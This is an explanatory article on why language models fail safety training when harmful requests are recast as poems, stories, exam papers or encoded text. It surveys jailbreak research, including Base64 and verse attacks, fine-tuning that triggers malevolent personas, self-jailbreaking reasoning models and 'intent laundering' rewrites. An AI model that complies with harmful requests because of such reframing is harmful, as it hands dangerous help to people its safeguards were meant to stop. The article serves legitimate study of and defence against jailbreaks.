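# Genre shifting as an explanation of safety failures in language models

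## How language models learn kinds of text and learn to refuse

Genre shifting is a proposed explanation of a common safety failure in large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, but a model that refuses a plainly worded request will often answer the same request when it is presented as a poem, a story, a scholarly task or a technical document. According to the genre-shift hypothesis, many of these failures occur because the input moves the model into a kind of text where answering is the likely continuation. Evaluating this hypothesis requires understanding how models learn to handle so many kinds of text, and how they later learn to refuse from much less material.

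### A mixed collection of texts

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model is given the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This is repeated an enormous number of times. Predicting well takes more than remembering phrases, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a worked multiplication requires knowing how to multiply, and continuing a story requires some model of what its characters want.

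Most training text comes from the web, and the mixture is very uneven. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for one large English web corpus, using labels from an automatic classifier. Wikis and other informational pages made up about 695 billion tokens, news and blogs 545 billion, discussion forums 314 billion, how-to pages 100 billion, and song lyrics and poems 20 billion. The researchers also trained small models on one kind of text each. On standard benchmarks, none of these matched a model trained on the whole mixture, so a developer who wants a capable model has reason to keep many kinds of text in the mixture, including poems.

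### One question in four genres

Take a harmless question, how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth, and write it four ways.

| Genre | The request | What usually comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Chat message | How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth? | Advice to the person asking |
| Screenplay | A kitchen, ten minutes before the guests arrive. Marta holds up the tablecloth. "There's wax all over it. How do we get this out?" | Another character's reply, which may be advice or a joke |
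| Exam paper | Question 4. Explain how to remove candle wax from cotton and why the method works. (6 marks) | A model answer, or Question 5 |
| Journal article | This study compares three treatments for the removal of paraffin wax from woven cotton. | Methods, then results |

The rows share a topic but differ in genre. A genre is a conventional kind of text with its own purpose and expected continuation. Lee (2001), in *Genres, Registers, Text Types, Domains, and Styles*, quotes an earlier scholar who similarly said that a genre sets the conditions for beginning, continuing and ending a text.

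Register is the vocabulary and grammar typical of a situation of use. "Paraffin wax" and "woven cotton" belong to the register of the laboratory, and "there's wax all over it" belongs to that of conversation. In *Register, Genre, and Style*, Biber and Conrad distinguish register from genre by where their features appear in a text. Register features occur throughout and serve a function. Conversation, for example, is full of "I", "you" and questions because two people are addressing each other. Genre features are conventional and may occur only once, often at the start or the end, as the greeting of a letter does. Style, for Biber and Conrad, reflects the aesthetic preferences of an author or a period, so two screenwriters would give Marta different lines.

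Framing is the stated or implied setting of a request, whatever its wording. If the person in the first row adds that they run a hotel laundry, the framing changes, but the text is still a chat message in an everyday register.

Genre, register and framing are hard to separate in an experiment. Turning a chat message into a journal article changes the genre, the register and usually the framing all at once, and any of these changes might explain what the model then does. Linguists also often treat "genre" and "register" as interchangeable, as Lee complains, and Myntti and colleagues use "register" for what many computer scientists call genre. Topic can be separated from genre fairly cleanly. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats such as academic writing, tutorial and creative writing. They then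 measured how much one label reveals about the other, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), and found a value of about 0.10.

### Why prediction rewards recognising the genre

Since the same question leads to different continuations in different genres, a model that identifies the genre will predict better. The reasoning has a simple form:

P(next words | text so far) = the sum, over all genres, of P(genre | text so far) × P(next words | genre, text so far)

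Suppose the text so far is only "How do we get this out?", and a household-advice forum and a screenplay are equally likely sources. Suppose instructions come next in 60% of forum threads and 10% of screenplays (the figures are invented). The chance of instructions is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 35%. If a scene heading above the same question makes a screenplay 95% likely, the chance falls to 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 12.5%. The genre-shift hypothesis applies this arithmetic to refusals.

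Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give a formal theory of this type. They assume that each training document is generated by drawing a hidden "concept" and then drawing words given that concept. Their example of a concept is the Wikipedia biography, which tends to run from name to nationality to occupation. They prove that a model which fits such data perfectly will infer the concept behind a prompt, provided the prompt contains enough evidence of the concept to outweigh the differences between prompts and ordinary documents. Neural networks trained on a small artificial dataset behaved much as the theory predicts, and this behaviour depended on the hidden concepts in the data. Real pretraining text is far messier, and the theory was meant to explain how models pick up a task from a few examples. *How Few-shot Demonstrations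 Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) builds on it to analyse safety defences.

In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify a text's genre from the internal states of Mistral-7B, a small open model. With five broad categories, including narrative, speech and code, the best probe reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 would mean no errors. With eight categories of real web pages, which resemble one another more, the best score was 0.71. Probes on a copy of the network with random weights did worse on both datasets, so the model's training contributed to these scores. Probes can show that the model carries information about genre, but not that it uses this information when choosing the next word.

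Another approach is to tell the model where each document comes from. For the first 90% of training, *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) places the source's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses performed as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinarily trained model did after 100 billion. Labels for topic and format made no noticeable difference there, and *Beyond URLs* (2025) also found no gain from coarse labels. Such labels may be redundant because a model can quickly tell a tutorial from a news story, or a category like "tutorial" may be too broad to help. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) gives some support to the first explanation, since it found that models can recognise genre-level style in very short segments of text.

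In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that training on artificial data with source labels improved a model's performance when the later prompt was long enough to reveal the hidden type of text, and worsened it when the prompt was too short.

### Learning to refuse

Pretraining produces a model that continues documents. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, so that the assistant's turns come closer to what they want. Safety training is the part of this further training that teaches the model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. Refusals often include a reason or a safer suggestion.

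The simplest training material is a set of examples, each pairing a harmful request with a suitable refusal. Developers can also train the model on feedback. People compare several answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer, often using a second model trained to predict the ratings. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of this process at Anthropic, in which some workers chose the most helpful and honest answers while others looked for harmful ones and ranked them. An AI system can also supply the ratings, following written principles. A document of such principles may be called a "constitution" or a "model spec", and RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* treats both as basic tools for shaping a model's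 character.

Whatever the method, the requests in published safety data are mostly direct. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) gives a typical small example, a training set of 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 unsafe ones. Its two sample entries are both plain commands to list the steps for making something, a tiramisu in one and a bomb in the other. Test sets are similar. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) lists several, including one of 939 instructions that a responsible model should refuse and another of 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) notes that such datasets usually consist of unsafe user instructions.

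This is partly because the product is a chat assistant, so its training material takes the form of chat. Direct requests are also quicker to write, easier to sort into categories such as fraud or malware, and harder for raters to misread than a harmful request inside a three-page story. The leading companies do not publish their full safety data, which may well be more varied. But Peláez-González and colleagues note that preference data cannot feasibly cover everything a model saw in pretraining.

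A model can also over-refuse, turning down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) tests for this with harmless questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones.

### Counting failures

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safety training was meant to prevent. Researchers usually measure jailbreaks by their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. If 200 harmful requests get 8 unsafe answers when worded plainly and 70 when rewritten as verse, the rate rises from 4% to 35%.

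Researchers can quickly sort safe answers from unsafe ones by searching for stock phrases of apology, but *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found this less reliable for models that reason at length before answering. Many studies therefore use a judge model, a language model that labels each answer as safe or unsafe. Judges make mistakes, which matter a lot when unsafe answers are rare. If the judge in the example wrongly flags one safe answer in twenty, the measured rate of unsafe answers is about 9% for plain requests and about 38% for verse. The gap in percentage points hardly changes, but the ratio between the rates falls from almost nine to about four. A judge may also label verse less accurately than prose.

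### *Jailbroken* and its two failure modes

Later work most often starts from the explanation of jailbreaks that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt gave in *Jailbroken* (July 2023). They tested 30 methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all long since superseded. Their main set had only 32 harmful requests, drawn from the companies' own safety testing. They labelled each response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear, and did not grade the answers for accuracy. When the requests were made without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Claude answered none.

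Wei and colleagues proposed two ways safety training fails. In the first, competing objectives, training gives the model several aims (predict text well, follow instructions, avoid harm) and the input makes them conflict. For example, a harmful request may come with individually harmless rules about the wording of the reply that a normal refusal would break. GPT-4 answered 25% of such requests and Claude 16%. When the researchers inverted the rules, both figures dropped to zero.

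The second, mismatched generalization, occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of input than safety training does, so the model can handle some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. The researchers' clearest example was Base64, a code that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. When both the request and the reply were in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% of the time and Claude 38%.

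In the same experiments, when asked to write the harmful content as a Wikipedia article, GPT-4 answered 38% of requests and Claude answered none. A method labelled "poems" succeeded 12% of the time on each model, or on four requests out of 32. Wei and colleagues give website articles as an example of mismatched generalization, but they did not set out to study genre or separate it from other changes to the text.

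The researchers used the two failure modes to design new attacks, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one attack succeeded on each model. These results are evidence for the theory behind the attacks, but they do not prove it. It was reasonable to guess that the safety data contained no Base64, but nobody outside the companies could inspect that data, and the researchers concede that their confirmation is indirect. Peláez-González and colleagues later added a third weakness, lack of robustness, which occurs when safety training includes a kind of harmful request but has too few examples of it.

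*Jailbroken* also made a prediction: larger models and more data would not solve either problem. The argument about competing objectives rests on the quantity that training maximises. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, that was roughly

rating of the answer − penalty for drifting from the earlier model + reward for still predicting pretraining text

and a bigger model trained on this sum still faces the same trade-off between safety and the rest. With mismatched generalization, scale could make matters worse, because each new ability is one more thing for safety training to cover. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the Base64 requests, mostly because it could not read them. GPT-4 could. On the other hand, the most successful role-play jailbreak worked 97% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% on GPT-4, so the larger model was not weaker across the board. The two also differed in their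 safety training, which makes them a poor test of size alone.

The prediction needs some care when applied to genre, because much weaker models could already continue a story or an exam paper, whereas Base64 became a problem when models became able to read it. If safety training has little effect in those genres, new abilities are not the reason, and one has to look at what the safety data contained.

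Wei and colleagues suggested bringing in human values from the start of pretraining. Researchers have since tried versions of this, including *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) and *Safety Pretraining* (2025). *Safety Pretraining* recast some harmful topics as educational text. To teach refusals, however, it rewrote harmful web pages as dialogues between a user and an assistant, so the model still learned to refuse in the form of a chat.

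## The view that a change of genre switches off refusal

The genre-shift hypothesis rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. From the text so far, a model infers what genre it is in.
2. What the model writes next depends on that genre, because genres differ in how they normally continue.
3. Safety training made the model much less likely to supply harmful content when someone asks for it directly in a chat, and had less effect in other genres.
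4. So a prompt that moves the model into another genre will often get an answer that the same request would not get in a chat.

Each premise has some support from evidence that doesn't involve jailbreaks. The weakest step is from recognising a genre to acting on it, which Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues could not show with their probes. The argument therefore needs evidence that when a model infers what kind of text it is dealing with, its behaviour can change broadly, even on matters the text never mentions.

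### Weird generalization

Some of the best evidence comes from fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model a little further on a small dataset. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species, according to their abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reposted in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026). The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds, for example by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Betley and colleagues call this weird generalization.

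Fine-tuning on old bird names teaches a model nothing about telegraphs, so the link between them presumably comes from pretraining, where texts with old bird names also tend to mention old technology. Hardly any of those texts combine Victorian bird names with otherwise modern content, so the easiest way for a model to fit the new data may be to imitate the period in general.

In another of their experiments, the change depends on the prompt, which makes it more like a jailbreak. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator in *Terminator 2*. Telling this model that the year was 1984, the year of the first film, was enough to make it adopt the malevolent goals of that film's Terminator.

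Until recently researchers had only a few dozen such cases, built by hand or found by accident. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search. They produced 6,575 datasets that read like ordinary training material but change a model's behaviour somewhere else. One of the behaviours they aimed for was a 19th-century persona. The effects are hard to foresee. Machine-learning researchers who examined 64 of the datasets predicted the side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model.

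There is no agreed explanation. Ye and colleagues list three candidates from earlier work: training selects a persona, the effect is ordinary learning from the data, or it follows from the geometry of the model's internal states. The persona account is the closest to the genre-shift hypothesis, but it concerns who is speaking rather than the kind of text. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 90 individually harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, and the model took on a Hitler persona, which it would be odd to call a genre. Weird generalization makes it likely that models learn behaviour in bundles and that a small cue can trigger a whole bundle, but it doesn't establish that "poem" or "screenplay" is such a bundle.

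### The mixture formula

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave an early mathematical version of the idea. They treat a language model as a weighted mixture of components, for instance one for each source of its training text. Some components behave well and others badly, and a prompt changes their weights. They prove that if the badly behaved part has any weight and differs enough from the rest, some prompt will make the model behave like that part. Training that reduces the bad part's weight without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to such prompts.

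Their theorem concerns good and bad behaviour in general. Applied to genres, the mixture is the earlier formula for the next words, with compliance in their place:

P(compliance | prompt) = the sum, over all genres, of P(genre | prompt) × compliance rate in that genre

A hypothetical model has only two genres, chat and story. It complies with one particular harmful request 2% of the time in a chat and 60% of the time in a story. All the figures here are invented.

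| How the request arrives | P(chat) | P(story) | Calculation | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.60 | about 5% |
| Inside a story | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.60 | about 54% |

More than half of the 5% for the plain request comes from the small chance that the text is a story. Training the model to always refuse in chat would lower the two results only to 3% and 54%. Cutting the story rate from 60% to 10% would lower them to about 2% and 9%.

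A little rewriting may be enough to raise the probability of "story" from 5% to 90%, because independent cues multiply the odds. If each cue is 5.5 times as likely in a story as in a chat, one cue raises the probability of a story from 5% to 22%, two raise it to 61%, and three to 90%. Compliance rises from 5% to 15%, then 38%, then 54%.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found curves of this shape in real models. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, up to 128 examples of a persona answering yes-or-no questions. Three of the five personas were dark, such as a narcissist. The probability that the model would answer in character rose slowly, then sharply, then levelled off. A formula that adds up the evidence for the persona on a logarithmic scale predicted results that weren't used to fit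 it, with a correlation of 0.98.

The researchers could also make the sudden rise come earlier or later by adding a fixed direction to the model's internal states. In their theory, this changes how probable the persona was before the model saw any examples. These results are impressive support for the general idea that a model weighs hypotheses about its context, although the hypotheses here were personas and the behaviour was a one-word answer.

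If the compliance rate in each genre can vary freely with the wording of the prompt, the mixture formula holds for any model by the ordinary rules of probability. The formula is informative about jailbreaks only if the rate in each genre stays roughly fixed for a given request. In that case, rewriting the prompt must work by changing the genre, and not by, say, making the harm harder to notice.

### Two versions of the hypothesis

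Why would the compliance rate be 2% in one genre and 60% in another? It helps to split the rate into two factors:

compliance rate = rate without safety training × (1 − the share that safety training removed)

In the invented example, the chat rate might be 80% × (1 − 0.975) = 2%. If safety training had no effect on stories, the story rate might be 60% × (1 − 0) = 60%.

The compliance-norm version of the hypothesis mainly concerns the first factor. On this view, the model complies because texts of that genre in its pretraining data normally go on to supply the content. An exam question is followed by a sample answer, and a character who asks an expert for help usually gets it. This is the strong form of the hypothesis because it explains both where the answer comes from and why the model doesn't refuse.

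According to the coverage version, which is about the second factor, safety training included too few harmful requests in that genre, so the model's general readiness to help is still intact there. The genre itself need not favour an answer. A model could have both problems if a genre invites answers and the developer never covered it in safety training.

Most researchers who explain jailbreaks by genre come closer to the coverage version. Icaro Lab, an Italian research group, reported a large effect of verse in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) and drew on the two failure modes from *Jailbroken*. A follow-up by Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), states the coverage version directly when it describes poetic prompts as "abundantly represented during pretraining but underrepresented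 in alignment data".

In the follow-up, the models had to analyse a short tale that contained harmful material. Bisconti and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the unfamiliar form and partly to a conflict between avoiding harm and interpreting the tale, which looks like a legitimate task. They add that both mechanisms probably operate in the poems as well. If so, an attack with tales cannot show how much of the effect is due to genre.

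Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026) state the coverage version most fully in *Voices Across Registers*. They used kinds of fan fiction, including screenplays and diaries, which they call registers but which are mostly genres in the sense used here. They argue that models learn these from millions of stories in pretraining, while safety training has not dealt with their harmful uses. Labelling whole genres as unsafe would block a great deal of legitimate creative writing, so they want developers to teach models to tell harmful from legitimate uses within each genre, and to check the models' answers as well. Their results fit a gap in safety training, but they say the results do not show that any particular register was missing from the data.

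The compliance-norm version has fewer defenders. A commentator's essay, *Why poetry breaks AI*, suggests that a refusal would be a very unlikely line in a poem, which makes it harder for the model to refuse without leaving the genre. The essay also offers the coverage explanation as a possibility. Farzulla (2026), in *Genre Mimicry vs. Ethical Reasoning in Abliterated Language Models*, goes much further and argues that refusal is a convention of professional writing. According to Farzulla's "Genre Mimicry Hypothesis", whether a model warns or refuses depends substantially on whether the genre that a prompt evokes normally contains such language. For example, advice to get permission first is normal in a security tutorial but not in a crime novel. On this account, safety training mostly amplifies habits of caution that were already in the pretraining data, and fiction works as a jailbreak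 because those habits are rare in fiction.

### What each version predicts

All versions of this view predict that changing the genre will often raise the attack success rate, so another demonstration that stories or poems work does little to show which version is right. Their predictions differ in less obvious cases.

| Case | Compliance-norm version | Coverage version |
|---|---|---|
| A model before safety training | Compliance already differs between genres | Genres may be equal; the gap opens with safety training |
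| Encoded text, which has no ordinary genre | Little reason to expect an answer | An answer, if safety data contained no encoded requests |
| Verse, which seldom gives instructions | A weak effect, with replies that tend to stay in verse | A strong effect, if safety data contained little verse |
| A genre in which refusal is normal | Refusal, even without safety data in that genre | An answer, unless safety data covered the genre |
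| Pretraining stories rewritten so that characters decline to explain | Fewer answers in stories | Little change, unless the rewriting amounts to safety training |
| Harmful verse requests, with refusals, added to safety data | Some improvement, against the pull of the genre | Improvement roughly in line with the amount added |

These predictions apply to each version on its own. Someone who accepts both versions could explain several of the results, so they would need to say in advance how much each factor contributes.

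### Encoded text and verse

Encoded text is harder for the compliance-norm version to explain. Models answered about a third of the Base64 requests in *Jailbroken*. Base64 strings occur on the web, but people have no tradition of asking and answering questions in Base64, so the model has no norm of compliance to follow. Missing safety data explains the result directly, and Long, Peng and colleagues say more generally in *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize* that safety training often fails on linguistic formats it didn't include.

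A defender of the compliance-norm version can fairly reply that the genre-shift hypothesis was only meant to explain many jailbreaks, and that encoding is not one of them. But the defender then needs a second explanation for encoding, while the coverage version explains both kinds of jailbreak the same way. The weakness of the coverage version is that genre adds very little to the explanation. On this version, a poem and a string of letters and digits both get past the safety training because the developer trained the model on too few harmful requests in those forms. This makes the coverage version an account of mismatched generalization, with genre as one way an input can be unfamiliar.

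Verse poses another problem for the compliance-norm version. Some poetry is instructional (Virgil's *Georgics* covers ploughing and beekeeping), but a poem that raises a practical question usually doesn't go on to give a procedure. A model that simply continued a poem as poems usually continue should produce more verse, much of it useless to anyone planning harm. Yet Icaro Lab's poems had an average attack success rate of 62% across 25 models.

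The suggestion that refusals are unlikely lines in a poem doesn't solve this. It explains why the model fails to refuse, but an answer still has to come from somewhere. Suppose a model continues a harmful poem with a refusal 2% of the time, with instructions 5% of the time and with more imagery the other 93%. It has almost stopped refusing, and its attack success rate is only 5%. (These figures are invented too.)

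A better explanation is that the model is no longer following the conventions of verse. Its training as an assistant taught it to look for the request in whatever a user sends and to be helpful, and this carried over to poems while refusal did not. That favours the coverage version, but it doesn't explain why helpfulness carried over better than refusal, since training for helpfulness also consists largely of ordinary prose. The helpful examples may be more numerous and more varied, but nobody outside the companies that make the leading models can check this for those models.

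The form of the replies would help test this view. If a model answers a harmful poem with practical prose, it is behaving as an assistant that has understood a request. If it gives the harmful content in verse, the genre is still shaping the output, though the user may have asked for verse.

### Genres where refusal is normal

Refusals are common in some genres. For example, a pharmacist may refuse a request for a prescription drug, and a help desk may refuse to answer a question about someone else's account. The compliance-norm version predicts that evoking such a genre will protect the model even if its safety data never included that genre. The coverage version predicts the opposite, so this would be a good test of the two.

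Farzulla comes closest to this view, though by a different route. Farzulla collected 215 responses from nine open models. Seven were "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed much of their tendency to refuse, often by removing the direction in their internal states that controls it. If cautious language remains after this removal and still follows the conventions of different fields, that would suggest some of it comes from pretraining.

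Warnings, disclaimers or refusals appeared in 78% of responses to requests about finance and fraud, 67% for chemistry, 51% for information security and 30% for violence. Farzulla attributes this order to writing conventions, since financial text is full of regulatory warnings and crime fiction has almost none. The gap between violence and the other subjects was 22 percentage points in the abliterated models and 30 in the two ordinary ones.

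This is poor evidence for an effect of genre, because finance, chemistry, security and violence are topics. Most of the prompts were direct questions or commands, so the study largely compares topics within a single genre. A couple of the violence prompts asked for fiction, which makes the effects of topic and genre even harder to separate. Farzulla did not check that the requests were equally severe, and names other possible causes, including weaker safety training on violence and a larger number of legitimate users such as novelists. One model showed the reverse pattern, with warnings in 80% of its responses on violence and 33% of the rest.

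A more basic problem is that a model can give a warning without refusing. A judge model rated 83% of the responses with disclaimers as unsafe, compared with 72% of those without. Finance had the most warnings, yet 96% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 68% for violence. The conventions of finance were supposed to make the model cautious, while violence was supposed to be the vulnerable subject.

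This result is still useful because it shows that, on the compliance-norm version, only a genre that conventionally withholds information could protect the model. Many professional genres, such as the safety data sheet, combine strong warnings with full technical detail, so a model that imitates them will warn the reader and then explain. Farzulla's prompts did not include a genre that withholds information.

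Farzulla says it would count against the hypothesis if warnings followed independent ratings of severity more closely than they followed genre, or if moving the same harmful content from one genre to another made no significant difference. The second test matters more for jailbreaks because it holds the topic fixed.

### Looking for compliance norms in the data

Examining pretraining text would test the compliance-norm version directly. A researcher could collect passages in which someone asks for dangerous information, sort them by genre, and count how often the text goes on to supply it. If screenplays usually cut away before the details, that would count against the version's account of screenplays. No published study appears to have made this count. Farzulla says that the study did not measure how often disclaimers occur in training data, and Luo and colleagues leave the origins of their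 effect in the training data to future work.

The closest work is *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026). Wang, Dravid and colleagues mainly used the base version of Olmo-3-7B, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant and whose training data is public. They fixed the first word or two of the model's response and let it write the rest. Some openings made the model much better at mathematics.

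To find out why, they edited the training data from a late stage of pretraining, in which most of the worked examples of step-by-step reasoning began with "okay". They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout and retrained the model. On a standard maths test, answers that began with "chicken" were correct 2% of the time after training on the original data and 37% of the time after training on the edited data. This is strong causal evidence that models learn from their data which kind of continuation follows which cue, even when the cue is arbitrary.

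Wang and colleagues then tried several openings on 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that resemble them. An apologetic opening led the base model to refuse both kinds, and its internal states moved closer to those for refusals in the training data. Two other openings used the same word and differed only in punctuation and spacing, but the model gave harmful answers to 0.2% of the unsafe requests with one and 42.4% with the other.

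These results both support and complicate the compliance-norm version. A model without the usual safety training both refuses and complies, and a tiny cue can determine which it does. But the two near-identical openings had opposite effects on safety, even though both moved the model's internal states towards the same kind of training document, worked reasoning. What the model learned about compliance was therefore much more specific than a category like "worked reasoning", and a category like "story" may also be too broad. The researchers edited the data only for the reasoning experiments, so the link between refusal and types of document is only a correlation. They also changed the start of the answer, whereas a change of genre usually happens in the request.

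The natural next experiment would be to edit the pretraining data to encourage refusal. *Safety Pretraining* already did something similar by rewriting web pages as conversations. If the compliance-norm version is right, these conversations should improve refusal more in chats than in stories. A good comparison would be to rewrite some of the same pages as stories in which nobody reveals the harmful details.

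Models may also learn norms of compliance after pretraining, when developers train them to follow harmless instructions. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, took 2,134 harmful requests from existing test sets and removed the words that only specified a form for the answer, such as a list. Of 36 models, 32 were more likely to comply when those words were present. The instruction data for the OLMo models are public, and the phrases that went with successful attacks occurred more often in the harmless instructions used to train those models to be helpful.

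Xiao and colleagues then tested the connection by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless examples. When the examples asked for poems, the model became much more likely to comply with harmful requests for poems, and the same happened with lists. Safety examples in the matching style did the most to prevent this. A request for a poem differs from a request written as a poem, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about Icaro Lab's results. It suggests that a model can learn a norm of compliance for a form of writing, much as in the compliance-norm version, but that it can do so very quickly and from the developer's helpfulness training. Counting what happens in old poems and screenplays would not detect such a norm.

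## Rival explanations: conflicting goals, unnoticed harm, and roles

Rewriting a harmful request as a poem or an exam paper changes more than its genre. The new version may also give the model a legitimate task, leave out alarming words, or seem to come from someone other than an ordinary user. Any of these changes could explain why the model answers, and each explanation has supporters.

A simple formula, offered only as an illustration, shows how the explanations relate:

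log-odds of answering = pull of the task − (perceived harm × weight given to harm)

Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of answering, and negative values mean that refusal is more likely. All the figures below are invented.

| Case | What changes | Calculation | Chance of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Nothing | 1 − (5 × 1) = −4 | about 2% |
| Conflicting goals | The pull of the task rises from 1 to 5 | 5 − (5 × 1) = 0 | 50% |
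| Unnoticed harm | Perceived harm falls from 5 to 1 | 1 − (1 × 1) = 0 | 50% |
| Roles | The weight given to harm falls from 1 to 0.2 | 1 − (5 × 0.2) = 0 | 50% |

Three different changes can produce the same attack success rate, so we can't tell from the rate alone which one occurred. The genre-shift hypothesis can be described using the same three quantities. In its compliance-norm version, a change of genre mainly makes the model more inclined to answer, and in its coverage version, it mainly reduces the weight the model gives to harm. Unlike its rivals, the hypothesis implies that genre still has an effect when the task, the visible harm and the apparent speaker all stay the same.

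### Conflicting goals

Developers train models to be useful as well as safe, and they count refusing a legitimate task as a mistake. Analyzing a story and writing a sample answer to an exam question are both legitimate tasks. If doing such a task well requires harmful content, refusing means failing the task, which isn't a drawback when a user asks for the content directly. On this view, the model may correctly identify the content as harmful but give more weight to the task.

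*Jailbroken*, by Wei and colleagues, attributes some safety failures to competing objectives. In this account, the model first follows the harmless part of an instruction because training penalised it for refusing harmless instructions. It then continues the reply because pretraining strongly favours continuing over abruptly changing direction.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for this contest inside two small and fairly old models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They studied a jailbreak that exploits the tendency to continue a text, and searched for the attention heads that mattered most to it. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Switching off some heads, which the researchers called safety heads, made the jailbreak succeed more often, while switching off others,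 which they called continuation heads, made it succeed less often.

Deng and colleagues then amplified the heads instead of switching them off. On one standard set of harmful requests, the jailbreak normally worked 16% of the time on Llama 2. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five cut this to 4%, and doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64%. The direction of these changes is unsurprising, because the heads had been sorted by their effect on the same jailbreak, but the size of the effect from so few heads is informative. It is less clear that the result favours conflicting goals over genre, because the compliance-norm version also relies on a drive to continue a text in the usual way, and the jailbreak set no legitimate task that could outweigh refusal.

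*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) provides a clearer example, in models that reason at length before they answer. After harmless training in reasoning, such a model may recognise that a request is harmful, then generate its own excuse for fulfilling it. This kind of failure therefore doesn't depend on the user changing the genre.

The conflicting-goals explanation and the genre-shift hypothesis make different predictions when the task and the genre are varied separately. If conflicting goals are the cause, a chat message that sets a legitimate task should succeed about as often as a journal article that sets the same task, and a poem that sets no task beyond the harmful request should usually fail. If genre shift is the cause, the journal article should succeed more often than the chat message, and the poem should often work. The two explanations also imply different repairs. If safety training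 covered too few genres, the repair is to add harmful examples in the neglected genre. If goals conflict, those examples will help only so far as they teach the model to rank safety above the task, and a model that learns this too crudely will start refusing to discuss harmless stories.

Icaro Lab's average attack success rate of 62% for poems seems hard to explain by conflicting goals, because it is unclear what legitimate task a harmful request in verse sets. A defender of this explanation could answer that interpreting the poem is itself a task, much as Bisconti and colleagues argue. But a plain request also has to be interpreted. The explanation would therefore fit any result unless its defender could measure how strongly a text prompts the model to perform a task before seeing whether the model complies.

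Both explanations could still be true of the same jailbreak. An exam paper is a genre meant to get questions answered, so putting a request in an exam paper also gives the model a task. The change of genre would then cause the conflict between goals.

### Unnoticed harm

Safety training may have taught models to react more to alarming words than to harmful aims. If so, a harmful request written as a poem or a technical document gets past the model because it happens to leave out those words, and a chat message rewritten without them would work just as well.

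The best evidence for this view comes from Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*. They found that two of the most widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, are full of phrases that make bad intent explicit, including stated wishes to avoid getting caught. Few people with something to hide would write like that. AdvBench is also very repetitive. By one measure of similarity, only about 11% of its requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems.

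The researchers then tested ten models on requests rewritten to remove what they call triggering cues while keeping the harmful aim and the relevant details. The average attack success rate rose from 4% to 88% on AdvBench and from 11% to 79% on HarmBench. It also rose from 4% to 88% on StrongREJECT, a third set that they had not used to design the rewriting. Every model had a success rate of at least 70% on the rewritten AdvBench and HarmBench requests, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which have a reputation for safety. An answer to a rewritten request counted as a success only if a judge model rated it both unsafe and usable in the real world.

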